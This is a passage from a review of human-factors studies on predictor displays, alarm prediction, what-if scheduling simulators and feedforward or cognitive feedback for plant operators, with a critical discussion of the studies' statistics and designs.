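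The computer calculated a hypothetical profit from prices it assigned to the ingredients, steam, water, running time and product. It is not obvious how a half-degree improvement in steadiness and a 1.8-point gain in conversion produced 73% more profit. Goillau points out that a small gain in output can be worth a lot, depending on the prices.

### What four operators can establish

Goillau reports that the temperature result was significant at the 0.1% level, which seems remarkably strong for data from four operators. If the recorder made no difference, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight.

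The certainty comes from how similar the four operators' improvements were. Goillau's statistical analysis implies that each operator's average profit rose by between £51 and £65, a strikingly narrow range given that some averages covered as few as two batches.

The test estimates chance variation from only two independent comparisons, the difference in improvement between the two operators who used the recorder first and the difference between the two who used it second. With so little data, the estimated variance will be less than a tenth of the true variance about one time in ten by chance, so the 0.1% should not be taken literally.

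Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gain, which is large compared with the differences between these operators. Practice doesn't explain it either, because half the operators used the recorder first.

It is harder to know what caused the gain and whether other operators would share it. The operators knew when they had the new recorder, the computer printed out each operator's performance after every batch, and a keen competition developed. The recorder also replaced the usual instrument on the control panel, so the operators may have benefited from a better chart as well as the prediction. Four people at one laboratory are too few to show how much operators vary.

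The small sample also makes the pH result uncertain. By the same method, the true average effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of £13 a batch and a gain of £29. The recorder did not help the pH group as reliably as it seems to have helped the temperature group, but pH prediction may still have been useful.

### Why the operators saw little use in it

The operators who had made more money with temperature prediction said it had little practical use. They thought it was "nice" to see the pens respond to the controls, but the temperature did not vary enough to need a forecast. Goillau suggests that they took in the information subconsciously. He also thinks they had become jaded because the laboratory had already tried several other aids on them.

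Another possibility is that the pens did not work as a forecast. The vessel took between 40 seconds and a minute to respond to a control, but the pens extrapolated the reading only 30 seconds ahead and moved only after it did, so they could not have shown operators the effect of the latest adjustment.

They magnified a slow drift that is hard to see in a single line. An operator could notice the pens spreading and make a small correction without thinking of it as using a prediction.

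The operators had asked for pH prediction, but pH moved faster than temperature and a straight line fitted it poorly. One operator used the pH forecast for a while, became disillusioned when the 30-second pen drifted, and gave up on it.

Goillau is too confident in concluding that predictive displays are preferable on all counts in direct comparisons, with the simulated reactor as an exception. The two-meter task is good evidence that a predictor can help people control an unstable system, but it is an abstract task that students did on a computer. The vessel gives the most realistic evidence, but the gain there may have come mainly from a clearer view of the current trend.

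### The trend record and the forecast

A predictor can easily get credit for what a simple graph of past readings would have done. The graph is flat during the dead time and doesn't help then, but once the variable is moving, operators can extend the line by eye, and that may be most of the forecast they need.

To measure how much a forecast adds, an experiment has to compare it with a trend record, but researchers often compared it with the current reading alone. In McCoy and Frost's first experiment on spacecraft rendezvous, as Goillau describes it, people did better when the display included the craft's past path. In their next experiment, people did better with a predicted path than with the current position alone. Neither experiment compared the predicted path with the past path. Clark and colleagues write that operators improve dramatically when a display shows a variable's history,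 even without a forecast.

Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001), in *The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control*, came closer to separating the effects of prediction and information over time. They borrowed ideas from project management, where managers compare progress with a schedule, and designed several displays for a simulated power plant. Participants had to detect and handle faults that affected either one part of the plant or all of it. Information over time significantly reduced their response times, both with and without prediction. Parush and colleagues recommend including both in control displays, but their result means that displays can provide some of the benefit without prediction.

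Besides plotting past values or predicting future ones, a display can show the current rate of change directly. Operators normally have to judge it from the slope of a graph. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, gave undergraduates graphs that also showed the rate as either a number or a line shape. This improved performance, particularly with the line shape.

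That fits the interpretation of Goillau's pens as a display of drift, because the spread between the pens also showed the rate of change as a shape. Experienced operators have spent years reading slopes, so they may gain less from such a display than students do.

### Predicting the next alarm

Operators often learn about a fault from alarms, and a serious fault can set off many. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery on 24 July 1994, the two operators on duty received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. An ordinary alarm also comes late, because it sounds only after a variable has crossed its limit.

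In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested Early Warning, a program that predicts which alarms are about to go off and when. They asked 61 chemical engineering students to watch a simulated depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane and similar light products from heavier ones. The column developed faults such as a failing pump or a loss of cooling water. The students did not have to control the column, but they had to pick the cause of the fault from a list as soon as they felt ready. They could look at graphs of the column's 23 variables.

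Each student diagnosed three faults with predicted alarms and three without, and the first fault in each set was practice. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer that named a fault in the right part of the column scored 0.5.

| | Without Early Warning | With Early Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to a diagnosis | 144 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Median time | 126 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Mean accuracy score | 0.701 | 0.648 |

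The time saving was significant (p = 0.033), but the difference in accuracy was not. The test for speed treated the answers as independent, even though each student gave several, so the p-value is only approximate. But the students' mouse clicks support the result. The predictions appeared an average of 28 seconds before the alarms, and students who used them opened the relevant graph about 14 seconds before the alarm.

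Adhitya and colleagues explain that accuracy did not improve because the students received the same information, only sooner. A predicted alarm shows that a temperature will cross its limit in 12 seconds, but not whether the cause is a pump or a cooling system. Seeing the alarm early therefore doesn't help a student who can't interpret it.

Low-scoring students may even do worse with Early Warning. The 21 students with the highest scores were about equally accurate in both conditions, with a mean of 0.94, and were about 15 seconds faster with Early Warning. Among the 20 with the lowest scores, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with Early Warning. They also checked fewer variables before answering, although a larger share of their clicks went to relevant ones. Adhitya and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from the same scores, so the drop needs to be tested again before anyone relies on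 it. The pattern is still worrying, because people who answer sooner in response to a warning have less time to watch how the fault develops.

More than 77% of the students found the predicted alarms helpful, although the alarms did not improve their accuracy. The operators at Warren Spring saw little use in an aid that apparently improved their results. In both groups, opinions of the aid were a poor measure of its effect on performance.

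*Predictive Information*, by Trujillo, Bruneau and Press, reports a similar split between speed and diagnosis in a NASA experiment on aircraft systems. Six private pilots and six other people used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching for failures. On some runs the display included a countdown to when a reading would reach its alert range. With the countdown, people noticed failures after 33 seconds instead of 64, and started the corrective checklist 153 seconds before the alert was due instead of 122.

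The effect on diagnosis was mixed and depended on the type of display and whether the person was a pilot. Every countdown in the experiment was correct, which could not be guaranteed in a plant.

### Training with a predictor

When testing Kelley's idea that predictors help people learn, it is easy to confuse beginners doing well while they have the predictor with beginners continuing to do well after they lose it.

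There is plenty of evidence that predictor displays make control tasks easier. In a simulated moon landing that Goillau cites, a typist with a predictor did better after a few tries than test pilots and astronauts without one. In a simulation of night landings on an aircraft carrier, inexperienced pilots with a predictor performed as well as experienced ones. Such results don't show that anyone has learned to do the task unaided.

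Evidence for the second is thinner. Goillau cites a study of simulated runway landings in which people who had trained with a predictor later did better on a conventional display than people who had not. His own reactor experiment had a similar result. The eight people who had practised with a predictor made more product afterwards in every condition, including the one with no predictor. Their advantage was about 56 units, on totals of roughly 1,000 to 1,200.

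The test statistic for this effect was 3.31, below the 4.75 needed for statistical significance. Goillau writes that the effect just misses significance, which overstates how close it came. A difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

Training with a predictor could also backfire. In the two-meter task, people using the perfect predictor watched the end of the path and kept it near the target. They no longer had to work out where the pointer was going, which is the skill they would need without the display.

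Some participants used gentler, smaller movements in the trials without a predictor, which Goillau thinks they probably learned from the trials with one. None of these experiments tested whether the learning lasted for weeks or months, which matters in a plant where an operator may wait a long time for the next emergency.

### Why nuclear control rooms held back

By 1982, the predictor display was 24 years old, but the nuclear industry was still not using it. Clark and colleagues gave four reasons. The best design for one type of reactor is probably not the best for another. Different manufacturers build their plants differently. Plants of different ages vary even when the same manufacturer built them. Finally, engineers did not completely understand how all the important variables in a plant affect one another.

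The first three reasons concern the cost of building and adjusting a model for each plant. The fourth is more serious, because no amount of adjustment will make the forecasts reliable if the people building the model don't know how the plant behaves.

The industry also saw predictors as a "sophisticated toy" with no operating record, which they could hardly acquire until plants installed them. Clark and colleagues proposed starting with plants' existing training simulators, with software that engineers could easily update when the plant changed.

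A straight-line recorder like Goillau's would have avoided all four objections because it needs no model of the plant. But it would have been a weak aid for the job Clark and colleagues had in mind, controlling a reactor's water level by hand during start-up, shutdown and low-power running. The level then depends on changes in water density, flow routes and pressure as well as on the feedwater, and extending a straight line through recent readings does not predict the effects of these changes.

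In *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid*, Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988) designed five displays for the 5-megawatt MIT Research Reactor, each with a different combination of current values, rates of change and predictions. The reactor's operators used the displays while controlling its power. Lau and colleagues report that the predictive information helped, and conclude that it would be particularly useful for operations that a crew rarely performs.

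That conclusion makes sense, because operators have had the least practice at those operations and are least able to predict the plant's behaviour themselves. According to Goillau, Blake took a similar view in 1968, regarding predictive displays as a very important part of any system for starting up a plant. One message he had in mind was a warning that a boiler would exceed its safe temperature if firing continued at the same rate.

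However, a research reactor is hundreds of times less powerful than a typical nuclear power station reactor, and much simpler to model. Engineers have also had the fewest chances to check a model against the real plant during rare operations.

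## Simulators for trying an action before taking it

A predictor display is based on an assumption about what the operator will do next, whereas a what-if simulator lets the operator enter a single action or a whole sequence to test. With Warner's off-line predictor, the operator could try only one control. A factory scheduler might use a simulator to test a whole day's work.

This freedom comes with extra work. The operator has to think of plans worth trying, compare the results and decide when to stop looking.

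At minute 5 of the unaided run, the heat already ordered will bring the tank to 22.5 degrees by minute 8 whatever the operator does. Suppose the operator can order −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5 degrees each minute and uses a simulator to plan the next four orders. The first of these orders takes effect at minute 9.

| Orders at minutes 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Minute 9 | Minute 10 | Minute 11 | Minute 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
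| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| −5, −5, −5, −5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| −5, −5, −2.5, 0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 10 |

An operator who tried only the first three plans might reasonably settle for the third, which leaves the tank 2.5 degrees too hot. The fourth plan is clearly better, but the operator has to think of it before the simulator can test it.

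Five possible orders in each of four minutes make 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 plans. A computer can run them all in less than a second. An operator who needs ten seconds to enter each plan and look at the result would take an hour and three-quarters. Planning ten orders instead of four raises the number of plans to almost 10 million. Time also passes while the operator tests plans. If the operator orders nothing at minute 5 because they are still using the simulator, the tank reaches the target a minute later, even with the best plan.

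A computer could try all 625 plans for the tank and pick the best, but scheduling a factory is harder. Goillau gives the number of possible schedules for J jobs on M machines as (J!)^M, so five jobs on three machines could have 1,728,000 schedules, and six jobs could have 373 million. Programmers have since found ways to reach good schedules without examining every possibility, but somebody still has to state the goals. Finishing urgent jobs on time often conflicts with keeping every machine busy, and a manager may not know how much of one to give up for the other until they can compare two actual schedules.

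One compromise is to have the computer search for good options and let the person choose among them. In a 1969 study by Rice that Goillau describes, a computer searched the possible combinations of orders for a machine that made corrugated cardboard, and the scheduler picked from the most efficient ones. This worked better than methods in which the computer also made the final choice.

### Trying out rules in a job shop

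Much of the early work on what-if simulators concerned the job shop, a workshop in which many different jobs need the same machines. Ferguson and Jones (1969), in *A Computer Aided Decision System*, modelled one on a time-sharing computer. Users chose a combination of scheduling rules, rather than placing every job by hand, and ran the model ahead to see the result. More than 300 managers and academics took part, and Ferguson and Jones offer the participants' response as evidence that the approach was practical.

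According to Goillau, in trials of a computer scheduling aid, most people working without it laid out a workable schedule on a chart and then adjusted it to improve it. Few could match the schedules that people made with the computer, and those who could were much faster when they had its help. Users liked being able to generate several schedules, because when working by hand they had felt they had no time to abandon their first. Their approval is weak evidence, since people tend to overrate what-if tools.

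In a 1970 follow-up, Jones and colleagues replaced the typewriter terminal with a screen. People using the typewriter had tried to reason out the merits of each combination of rules and used the computer to evaluate them, while those using the screen tried one combination after another to find the best.

In an experiment by Smith and Crabtree (1975), which Goillau also describes, people supervised a small simulated job shop and had to deliver a list of items by set times. One group could run the simulation forwards or backwards to test decisions. This group used the feature often, first to get a feel for the system, then to explore strategies, and later to correct small errors as they went.

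The group with the simulator did slightly better than the group without. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was small enough to have missed a real benefit. However, both groups searched in much the same way. Smith and Crabtree suggest that people couldn't hold enough in their heads to follow a plan through many steps in such a complicated system with long delays. The simulator worked out the consequences of each decision, but people still had to remember which branches they had explored and what they had found.

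A better picture of the problem may help with that. In another experiment, Smith (1976) gave two groups mathematically identical problems and the same kind of simulator. One group saw the problem as a network chart of tasks, and the other saw it as a warehouse to pack. The packing group did better, largely because they concentrated on the most promising areas.

Goillau counted how often people tested their plans. He had 36 students send steel ingots to four simulated furnaces, which took 10, 10, 15 and 20 minutes to heat an ingot. They aimed to have a hot ingot ready every five minutes. One set of buttons made a test load, which appeared as a bar on a time chart and could be erased. Another set made a real load, which could not be undone. Nine ingots can be assigned to four furnaces in 4⁹ = 262,144 ways, although many of these are impossible because they send an ingot to a furnace that is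 still in use.

Students who made more test loads did not generally produce better schedules. They probably tested more when they were struggling with the schedule, so this doesn't prove testing was useless. But four students did well while hardly using test loads. They relied on rules such as putting the next ingot in one furnace if it came soon and in another if it came later. Goillau thinks this worked because the task was simple enough to do well by planning only two or three ingots ahead.

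Those "if" rules also had an advantage over a test load because they covered several possible arrival times instead of one. The students knew only roughly when each ingot would arrive, as in the earlier experiments by Laios from which the task came.

### Planning with part of the schedule covered

Goillau's next experiment tested how far ahead a scheduler needs to see. It used data from a working job shop, although he could not get access to the shop. Schedules were laid out on a wooden board with 13 slotted channels, one for each machine. Each of the 55 jobs had one to four operations, and each operation was a coloured block whose length represented its duration. A job's operations had to follow a fixed order and could not overlap.

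The board was a kind of what-if simulator without a computer. A scheduler could move a block, see which other blocks it got in the way of, and move it back.

Fifteen undergraduates each made a schedule for a 40-hour period. Five could see the whole board. Another five scheduled the first 20 hours and then the last 20, and the other five worked in sections of 10 hours. When a student in either of these two groups finished a section, the experimenter covered it with clear perspex so that the student could see it but not change it.

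The students who saw the whole board kept the machines busiest. With the jobs available, machines could be in use at most about 80% of the time. Judging from the analysis of variance, the best and worst groups differed by 4 to 5 percentage points in machine use. Each group had only five people, but scores within groups varied little (the standard deviation was about 1.6 points), and the effect was significant at the 1% level. The groups did not differ reliably in how many jobs they left unfinished or how long the scheduling took.

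The students who worked in 10-hour sections tended to schedule the short jobs first and leave the long ones, some of which then stayed unscheduled. They all said they needed to see further ahead.

In Goillau's study, the 20-hour group did significantly worse than the 40-hour group and was not reliably better than the 10-hour group. This suggests that any threshold for adequate planning lies above 20 hours, although Goillau concludes that planning at least 20 hours ahead was adequate in this task.

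The perspex makes the result harder to interpret. Students who saw the whole board could look further ahead and also go back to change an early decision. The others could do neither, and some said that altering the earlier part would have helped. Part of the benefit may therefore come from being able to revise the schedule. A fairer test would let people see only 10 or 20 hours at a time but leave every block movable.

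The experiment also tested planning ahead under the conditions where it is most useful, because every job took exactly the time shown on its block and no machine broke down.

### The steel soaking pits

A British steelworks tested a what-if simulator for the operator of the soaking pits, the furnaces that reheat steel ingots before a mill rolls them. The tests took place in a realistic simulation and in the plant itself.

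Goillau quotes a description of a typical steelworks of the time, which made 1.2 million tons a year. Workers poured molten steel into moulds in batches of about 140 tons, called casts, to make ingots of about 5 tons each. Once the ingots had cooled enough, they came out of the moulds and went to one of 20 pits for reheating. The reheating time depended mostly on how long the ingots had been cooling, but also on the pit, the quality of the steel and the gas supply.

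The controller decided which pit each cast, or part of a cast, should go to. The rolling mill cost around £600 an hour to run, so the main aim was to keep it supplied with hot ingots. The mill stood idle if the ingots were ready too late, but ingots that were ready too early took up a pit and wasted fuel. Each choice also affected which pits would be free for later casts, which was hard to work out by hand. Controllers relied on experience and a few rules of thumb, and tended to make safe choices that kept the mill going but did not get the most steel through it.

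Ketteringham and O'Brien built a computer system that let the controller see the state of the pits, try out allocations and compare their long-term effects with what the mill would need. In limited simulation trials, the average number of ingots rolled per shift rose by 10.5%. The mill had fewer delays, and fewer ingots stayed in the pits too long. The operators said the system spared them tedious pencil-and-paper work and freed them to concentrate on the scheduling.

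The steelworks then tried the equipment in the plant. Bibby (1974) reported that it performed satisfactorily and that the scheduler's display was particularly successful, but that steel output rose only very slightly.

According to McEwing (1977), this was mainly because the schedulers could not make full use of the planning facility. They often had to abandon a plan because a pit was not free or the steel did not arrive on time.

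A long plan can easily fail even when each step is likely to succeed. Suppose a plan covers six casts, and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time with its pit free. If those chances are independent, the whole plan succeeds 53% of the time. At 70% per cast, it succeeds only 12% of the time. Even when plans fail, the simulator may have computed every one correctly from the arrival times it had.

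Breakdowns caused some of the disruption, but they cannot easily explain why results were so much worse in the plant than in the simulation. Ketteringham and O'Brien had included realistic breakdown patterns in the simulation, and the system still did well.

The simulation portrayed other people much less realistically. Researchers played the operators in neighbouring parts of the works. In the real plant, those areas coordinated poorly and decisions were slow to reach the people they affected. The controller had no direct link to the rolling mill operator, and some of the key people did not work well together. A plan could fail because someone further along the line had changed their mind without the controller knowing.

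Goillau suggests that the designers should have studied the whole job first and shown the controller how uncertain the arrival times were. Bibby thought it would help to connect more of the works to the system, with faster communication and more up-to-date data. Both remedies would mainly improve the information going into the simulator.

Another shop had more success with a simulator in daily use. *Load Forecasting, Priority Sequencing, and Simulation in a Job Shop Control System* (1966) reports that over three months of operation, the shop kept to its schedule better, had less unfinished work and spent less effort coordinating and chasing jobs. The foreman had the information to decide the order of work and depended less on coordinators. But the system also included load forecasts and priority rules, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the simulation.

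Steelworks continued to have trouble with scheduling tools. In *Development of Interactive Cast Scheduling System*, Shioya, Shiose and Aono (2016) write that many systems for steel production had gone unused because they failed to satisfy the operators. They explain that operators work with so many constraints and goals, some of which cannot be described logically, that the software could hardly produce a schedule that met their needs. These operators found the schedules unsuitable to begin with, whereas the schedulers in the soaking-pit trial wanted to follow their plans but events interfered.

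### Keeping the model in step with the plant

A what-if simulator is useful only if it starts from an accurate picture of the system's current state. Oliverson argued similarly in 1971, when many schedulers still planned on wall boards, that no board, however expensive, could succeed unless its data were accurate and current. Engineers now use the term digital twin for a model kept up to date by measurements from a running plant. An operator can copy the twin's current state and try an action on the copy without affecting the twin or the plant.

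Designers can update both the current state in such a model and its assumptions about how the equipment responds. Suppose a tank's heater has aged and delivers only 80% of the heat that the operator orders. The tank is at 0 degrees, no heat is on its way, and the operator orders 10 degrees. The simulator predicts that the tank will reach 10, but it reaches only 8. If the model then takes a new thermometer reading, it correctly starts the next trial from 8 but still overestimates the effect of the next order. If the computer also compares past orders with the temperatures that followed, it can work out that the heater is at 80% and that the first order should have been 12.5 degrees.

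Kelley's original predictor display already took fresh readings. In 1972, Kelley and Prosin took a step towards the second kind of update with an "adaptive display", which compared earlier predictions with what the system had done. A growing gap meant that the system had changed. Goillau reports that people in simulations used the display to judge the extent of such changes faster and more accurately. Nobody had put it to practical use by 1978.

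A digital twin of the soaking pits could have solved part of the problem in the plant trial. With live readings from the melting shop and the mill, the controller would have learned of a late cast sooner. But equipment readings would not have shown a decision that the mill operator had not yet made. Smith, McCoy and colleagues argue in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that the model behind a computerised problem-solver is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. Airline dispatchers and plant operators often know things that the model leaves out.

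What-if tools in control rooms can also reduce the search by having the computer look for problems. In a power grid, the control room's computers simulate the loss of each major line or generator in turn. A grid with 1,000 such components has 1,000 single losses to check, which is easy for a computer, but 499,500 possible pairs. If a single loss would overload the rest of the network, the operator still has to find a remedy but can test options on the model.

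In the 1970s, the Royal Radar Establishment at Malvern in England developed a similar tool for air traffic control. Its computer predicted aircraft paths up to 20 minutes ahead, with error limits, and used these predictions to find conflicts. The controller could try different solutions on the model before giving any instructions. Goillau mentions a small simulation experiment with encouraging results.

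Factory planners have also moved toward testing actions in simulation. Swann, in *The Use of Visual Interactive Simulation Techniques for Production Scheduling*, proposed using visual simulations to schedule batch chemical plants when people still did most of that work by hand. The engineering firm Haskoning now promotes simulation for day-to-day production planning. Its *Embedding predictive simulation in operational planning* describes a fault on a production line when the maintenance engineer is off sick. The planner can use simulation to test whether to switch products or do rework, which the firm calls "a risk-free way to understand the impact of different choices".

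Acting on the model's result carries risk, even though running the model poses none to the plant, because the planner may commit people and materials to a schedule that becomes unworkable an hour later.

Primetals, which makes equipment for steelworks, describes software that takes over more of the search for a plan. It adjusts the production schedule when orders, maintenance or the available production routes change. An operator often has to confirm the change, and a window on the control room's video wall prompts them to do so at once. The operator no longer needs to think of plans but has to judge whether the computer's plan is sound, which can be difficult without having seen the alternatives, especially under pressure to answer quickly.

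Those are descriptions of what the software does. To find out whether it helps the operator, researchers have to compare the same people's results on shifts with and without it. The live view of the plant should be the same on both kinds of shift, or the researchers will credit the simulator with gains that came from better information about the present. They should also record how many plans the operators try in the simulator, how many they put into action and how many they have to abandon, because a model that accurately reproduces past plant data might still produce plans that nobody can carry out.

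## Feedforward information and cognitive feedback in microworlds

A scheduler with a what-if simulator still has to think of plans worth testing, and an operator with a predictor display still has to decide how to respond to the predicted curve. Both tasks depend on how well the person understands the system. Psychologists have therefore tried to improve the person's thinking with feedforward information and cognitive feedback, neither of which provides a computed forecast.

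In the best-known experiment, showing people how the system behaved helped most, and advice beforehand came second. Later results were less consistent, particularly when the system kept changing while people thought. Part of the confusion arises because researchers have used the same names for quite different kinds of help.

### Three meanings of feedforward

In engineering, feedforward means measuring a disturbance and acting on it before it affects the result. Suppose a sensor in the tank's inlet pipe detects cold water that will lower the thermometer reading by 4 degrees at minute 6. Heating takes four minutes to affect the reading, so the controller orders 4 degrees of heating at minute 2 and the reading stays constant. A controller that relied on feedback would act only after the reading dropped, and its correction would show up four minutes later.

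Feedforward control works only for measured disturbances, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of their effect. If the cold water lowers the tank's temperature by 6 degrees instead of the estimated 4, the tank stays 2 degrees too cold until feedback corrects it. Engineers therefore usually combine feedforward with feedback.

In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*, Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger describe military commanders in similar terms. Orders take time to have an effect and reports take time to arrive, so a commander has to act on predictions. But battles are not fully predictable, so the commander also has to react to what has happened.

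*Enhancing the Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 1996) uses "feedforward" for a strategy that the person follows. Among people playing two decision games, high performers relied more on a feedforward strategy than low performers. A further study, in which the researchers made people use such a strategy, supported this finding.

Research on decision aids mostly uses "feedforward" to mean information given before a decision. Someone can receive such information and still control the system entirely by feedback, for example by reading the advice and then waiting for each thermometer reading before acting.

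### What cognitive feedback contains

Cognitive feedback comes from research on how experts make judgements. A weather forecaster, for example, judges tomorrow's weather from cues such as air pressure and cloud. Psychologists describe such judgements with the lens model, in which the person views what they are judging through the cues, as if through a lens. Researchers fit one formula that predicts the correct answers from the cues and another that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues, then compare the two.

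Hsiao, in *Exploration of Outcome Feedback for Dynamic Decision Making*, defines the model's terms. The standard equation connects them:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| rₐ, achievement | How closely the person's judgements match the correct answers |
| Rₑ, task predictability | How well the first formula predicts the correct answers from the cues |
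| Rₛ, consistency | How well the second formula predicts the person's judgements, and so how steadily the person applies their own policy |
| G, knowledge | How closely the two formulas' predictions agree, and so how well the person weighs the cues |
| C, unmodelled knowledge | Whether the person is picking up something real that both formulas miss |

Each term is a correlation, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

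The tank's unaided operator had two cues, the thermometer reading and the heat on its way. The correct order each minute is the heat the tank still needs after counting both. The operator ignored the heat on its way and consistently ordered half of what the thermometer alone suggested. Both the correct orders and the actual ones follow exactly from the cues, so Rₑ and Rₛ are both 1 and the equation's second term is zero. But over minutes 0 to 9, the correlation between the actual and correct orders is 0.41, so G is also 0.41.

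Another operator might weigh both cues correctly on average, but inconsistently. With an Rₛ of 0.7 and nothing else wrong, achievement would be 0.7. Explaining the dead time would do little for this operator, who already understands it and needs help applying the same rule every time.

In a 1992 paper, Balzer and colleagues distinguished three parts of cognitive feedback. Task information describes the system, such as the delay between the tank operator's orders and their effect. Cognitive information describes the person's own judgement, such as the operator's habit of ignoring heat that is still on its way. Functional validity information describes how well the person's judgements match the correct answers, which here is the correlation of 0.41. An operator who received only that number would know that something was wrong but not what to change.

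The lens model fits weather forecasting better than controlling a tank. Hsiao points out that a decision in a dynamic task changes the system, whereas a forecast does not change the weather. The decision also changes the cues the person sees next, so two operators who start differently soon face different problems. In a microworld with dozens of variables, nobody may know what the correct decision was. Microworld experimenters have mostly given people task information, which they can provide without knowing the correct answer for every decision.

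### Managing simulated software projects

Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, compared the three kinds of information in one experiment. Participants managed simulated software development projects. Such projects have delays because new staff need time to learn the job and take up the time of colleagues who teach them. Hiring can therefore slow a late project before it speeds it up.

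Participants with outcome feedback saw numerical reports of the project's main variables on the screen. Those with cognitive feedback could also open graphs of the relevant variables over time and a table summarising them. Those with feedforward had an hour of training before the task. Hsiao and Richardson say this training covered decision rules and strategies.

People with cognitive feedback performed best, people with feedforward came second, and people with outcome feedback alone did poorly. Hsiao and Richardson add that those with outcome feedback alone tended to change their decisions back and forth. But people with cognitive feedback took longer to decide and looked up more information. This is one of the few studies in their review in which practice did not improve performance.

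In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Feedback in dynamic decision making*, Goodwin (1991) compared the same three conditions in simulated software management and also found cognitive feedback best. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent replication and may describe the same experiment.

The order of the three groups is harder to interpret than it appears, because they differed in more than what they learned. The cognitive feedback group had graphs, which are useful even when they don't show how a system works. In an experiment by McGeorge and Burton (1989), described by Hsiao and Richardson, people controlled a much simpler system better with a graph of its behaviour than without one. Some of the benefit in the software projects may therefore have come from having a record of trends. The graphs were also available at every decision,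 whereas the training ended before the first decision.

Maxwell (1995) seemed to find the opposite in a simulated social welfare system, where decision rules helped people more than training in the system's causal loops. Hsiao and Richardson treat this as a contradiction and suggest that Maxwell's rules may have been more useful because they covered different scenarios and goals. They also note that Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid gave participants more informative reports of results, which may have helped them use the cognitive feedback.

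There may be no contradiction. Maxwell gave people task information about the causal loops during training, so both of his groups received feedforward information in the sense used here. His result suggests that it is better to teach a rule beforehand, but it doesn't show whether an on-screen explanation during the task would have worked better than either kind of training.

### When the system does not wait

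Gonzalez's 2005 experiment used a simulated water plant that, unlike a simulated software project, could not pause while the operator studied a graph. Water can arrive at any time in any of several tanks, each with its own deadline. The operator can run only a few pumps at once and has to keep deciding which ones. According to Gonzalez and colleagues' summary of the experiment, feedforward improved both learning and retention, while outcome feedback had no effect.

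In both this study and the software experiment, people did better with feedforward than with outcome feedback alone. The studies may seem to conflict, but they agree on this shared comparison.

Lerch and Harter (2001), in *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, give a more serious warning, because some of the kinds of support they tested made performance worse. They divide the operator's work into monitoring, which means keeping track of the important variables, and control, which means thinking of actions, comparing them and choosing one. In a real-time task these overlap and draw on the same limited attention. They ran two studies to test whether people would decide better with more attention to spare for monitoring, and whether feedback or feedforward support for control would help.

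An operator who checks eight tanks in turn, spending 2 seconds on each, returns to each tank every 16 seconds. If the operator also spends 8 seconds of every round reading advice, a tank that begins to overflow just after a check can go unnoticed for 24 seconds instead of 16. The advice has to improve the operator's decisions enough to make up for this delay, and even accurate advice may not do so if it takes too long to read.

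Lerch and Harter found that only some kinds of aid did harm. They conclude that designing a good aid takes a detailed understanding of how people think during the task.

Advice given beforehand doesn't compete for attention, but people have to remember it and recognise when it applies. Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger tested this with a commercial video game. Twenty-two students with no background in military tactics each played the same scenario ten times, using a force of 135 units to defend an airfield. To win, they had to destroy the attackers without losing more than a quarter of their own force. Before each battle, they predicted its outcome.

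Before every battle, half of the students also read ten pieces of advice written by an Army lieutenant colonel with 22 years' experience. For example, the colonel advised them to deal with attack helicopters immediately and said which soldiers to use.

The advice did not reliably improve the students' predictions, their share of victories or how well the two matched. The researchers excluded two students who lost all ten battles. That should leave 20 people, but they report nine in each group.

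Gonzalez and colleagues find encouraging signs in the detailed results. Students with the advice won faster in the last five battles, and their predictions took account of the enemy helicopters, which did matter to the outcome. Their performance also improved significantly over the ten battles (R² = 0.40), while the other students' improvement was not significant (R² = 0.26). This last comparison is weak because an R² of 0.40 only just reaches significance with ten battles, and the two trends are too similar to show that the groups differed. The study also used many measures on a small group, so one or two favourable results are not surprising.

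The paper offers a sensible explanation for the lack of a clear gain. Most of the advice was general and not tied to particular signs in the game, and an expert wrote it for people who may not have known enough to use it. The students had to read every item, but nobody checked whether they understood it.

"Feedforward" meant an hour of training in the software projects and ten short tips in the battle game. Time pressure probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. In the software projects, people could take the extra time that cognitive feedback required because the project did not advance while they studied it. In a water plant or a battle, the situation would get worse during that time.

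If that is right, an explanation on the screen suits slow systems, and a few specific rules learned in advance suit fast ones. An operator controlling a tank that takes minutes to respond would usually have time to look at a graph. To test this properly, researchers would have to give people the same aids in the same microworld, once with the clock running and once with it stopped.

### A rule to follow

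Sterman's simulated economy, a game called STRATEGEM-2, can be played well with a simple rule that Richardson and Rohrbaugh devised:

order = 2 × depreciation + ½ × shortfall − equipment already on order

Depreciation is the equipment that wears out in one round. The shortfall is the amount by which all unfilled orders exceed production capacity, or zero if they don't. At the start of the game, 50 units wear out each round, there is no shortfall, and 50 units are on order, so the rule gives 100 + 0 − 50 = 50, which keeps the economy steady. If unfilled orders then rise to 550 against a capacity of 500, the rule gives 100 + 25 − 50 = 75. The tank's operator left out the last term, the units already on order.

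Following the rule throughout gives a score of 67, far better than the average of 591 in Sterman's experiment.

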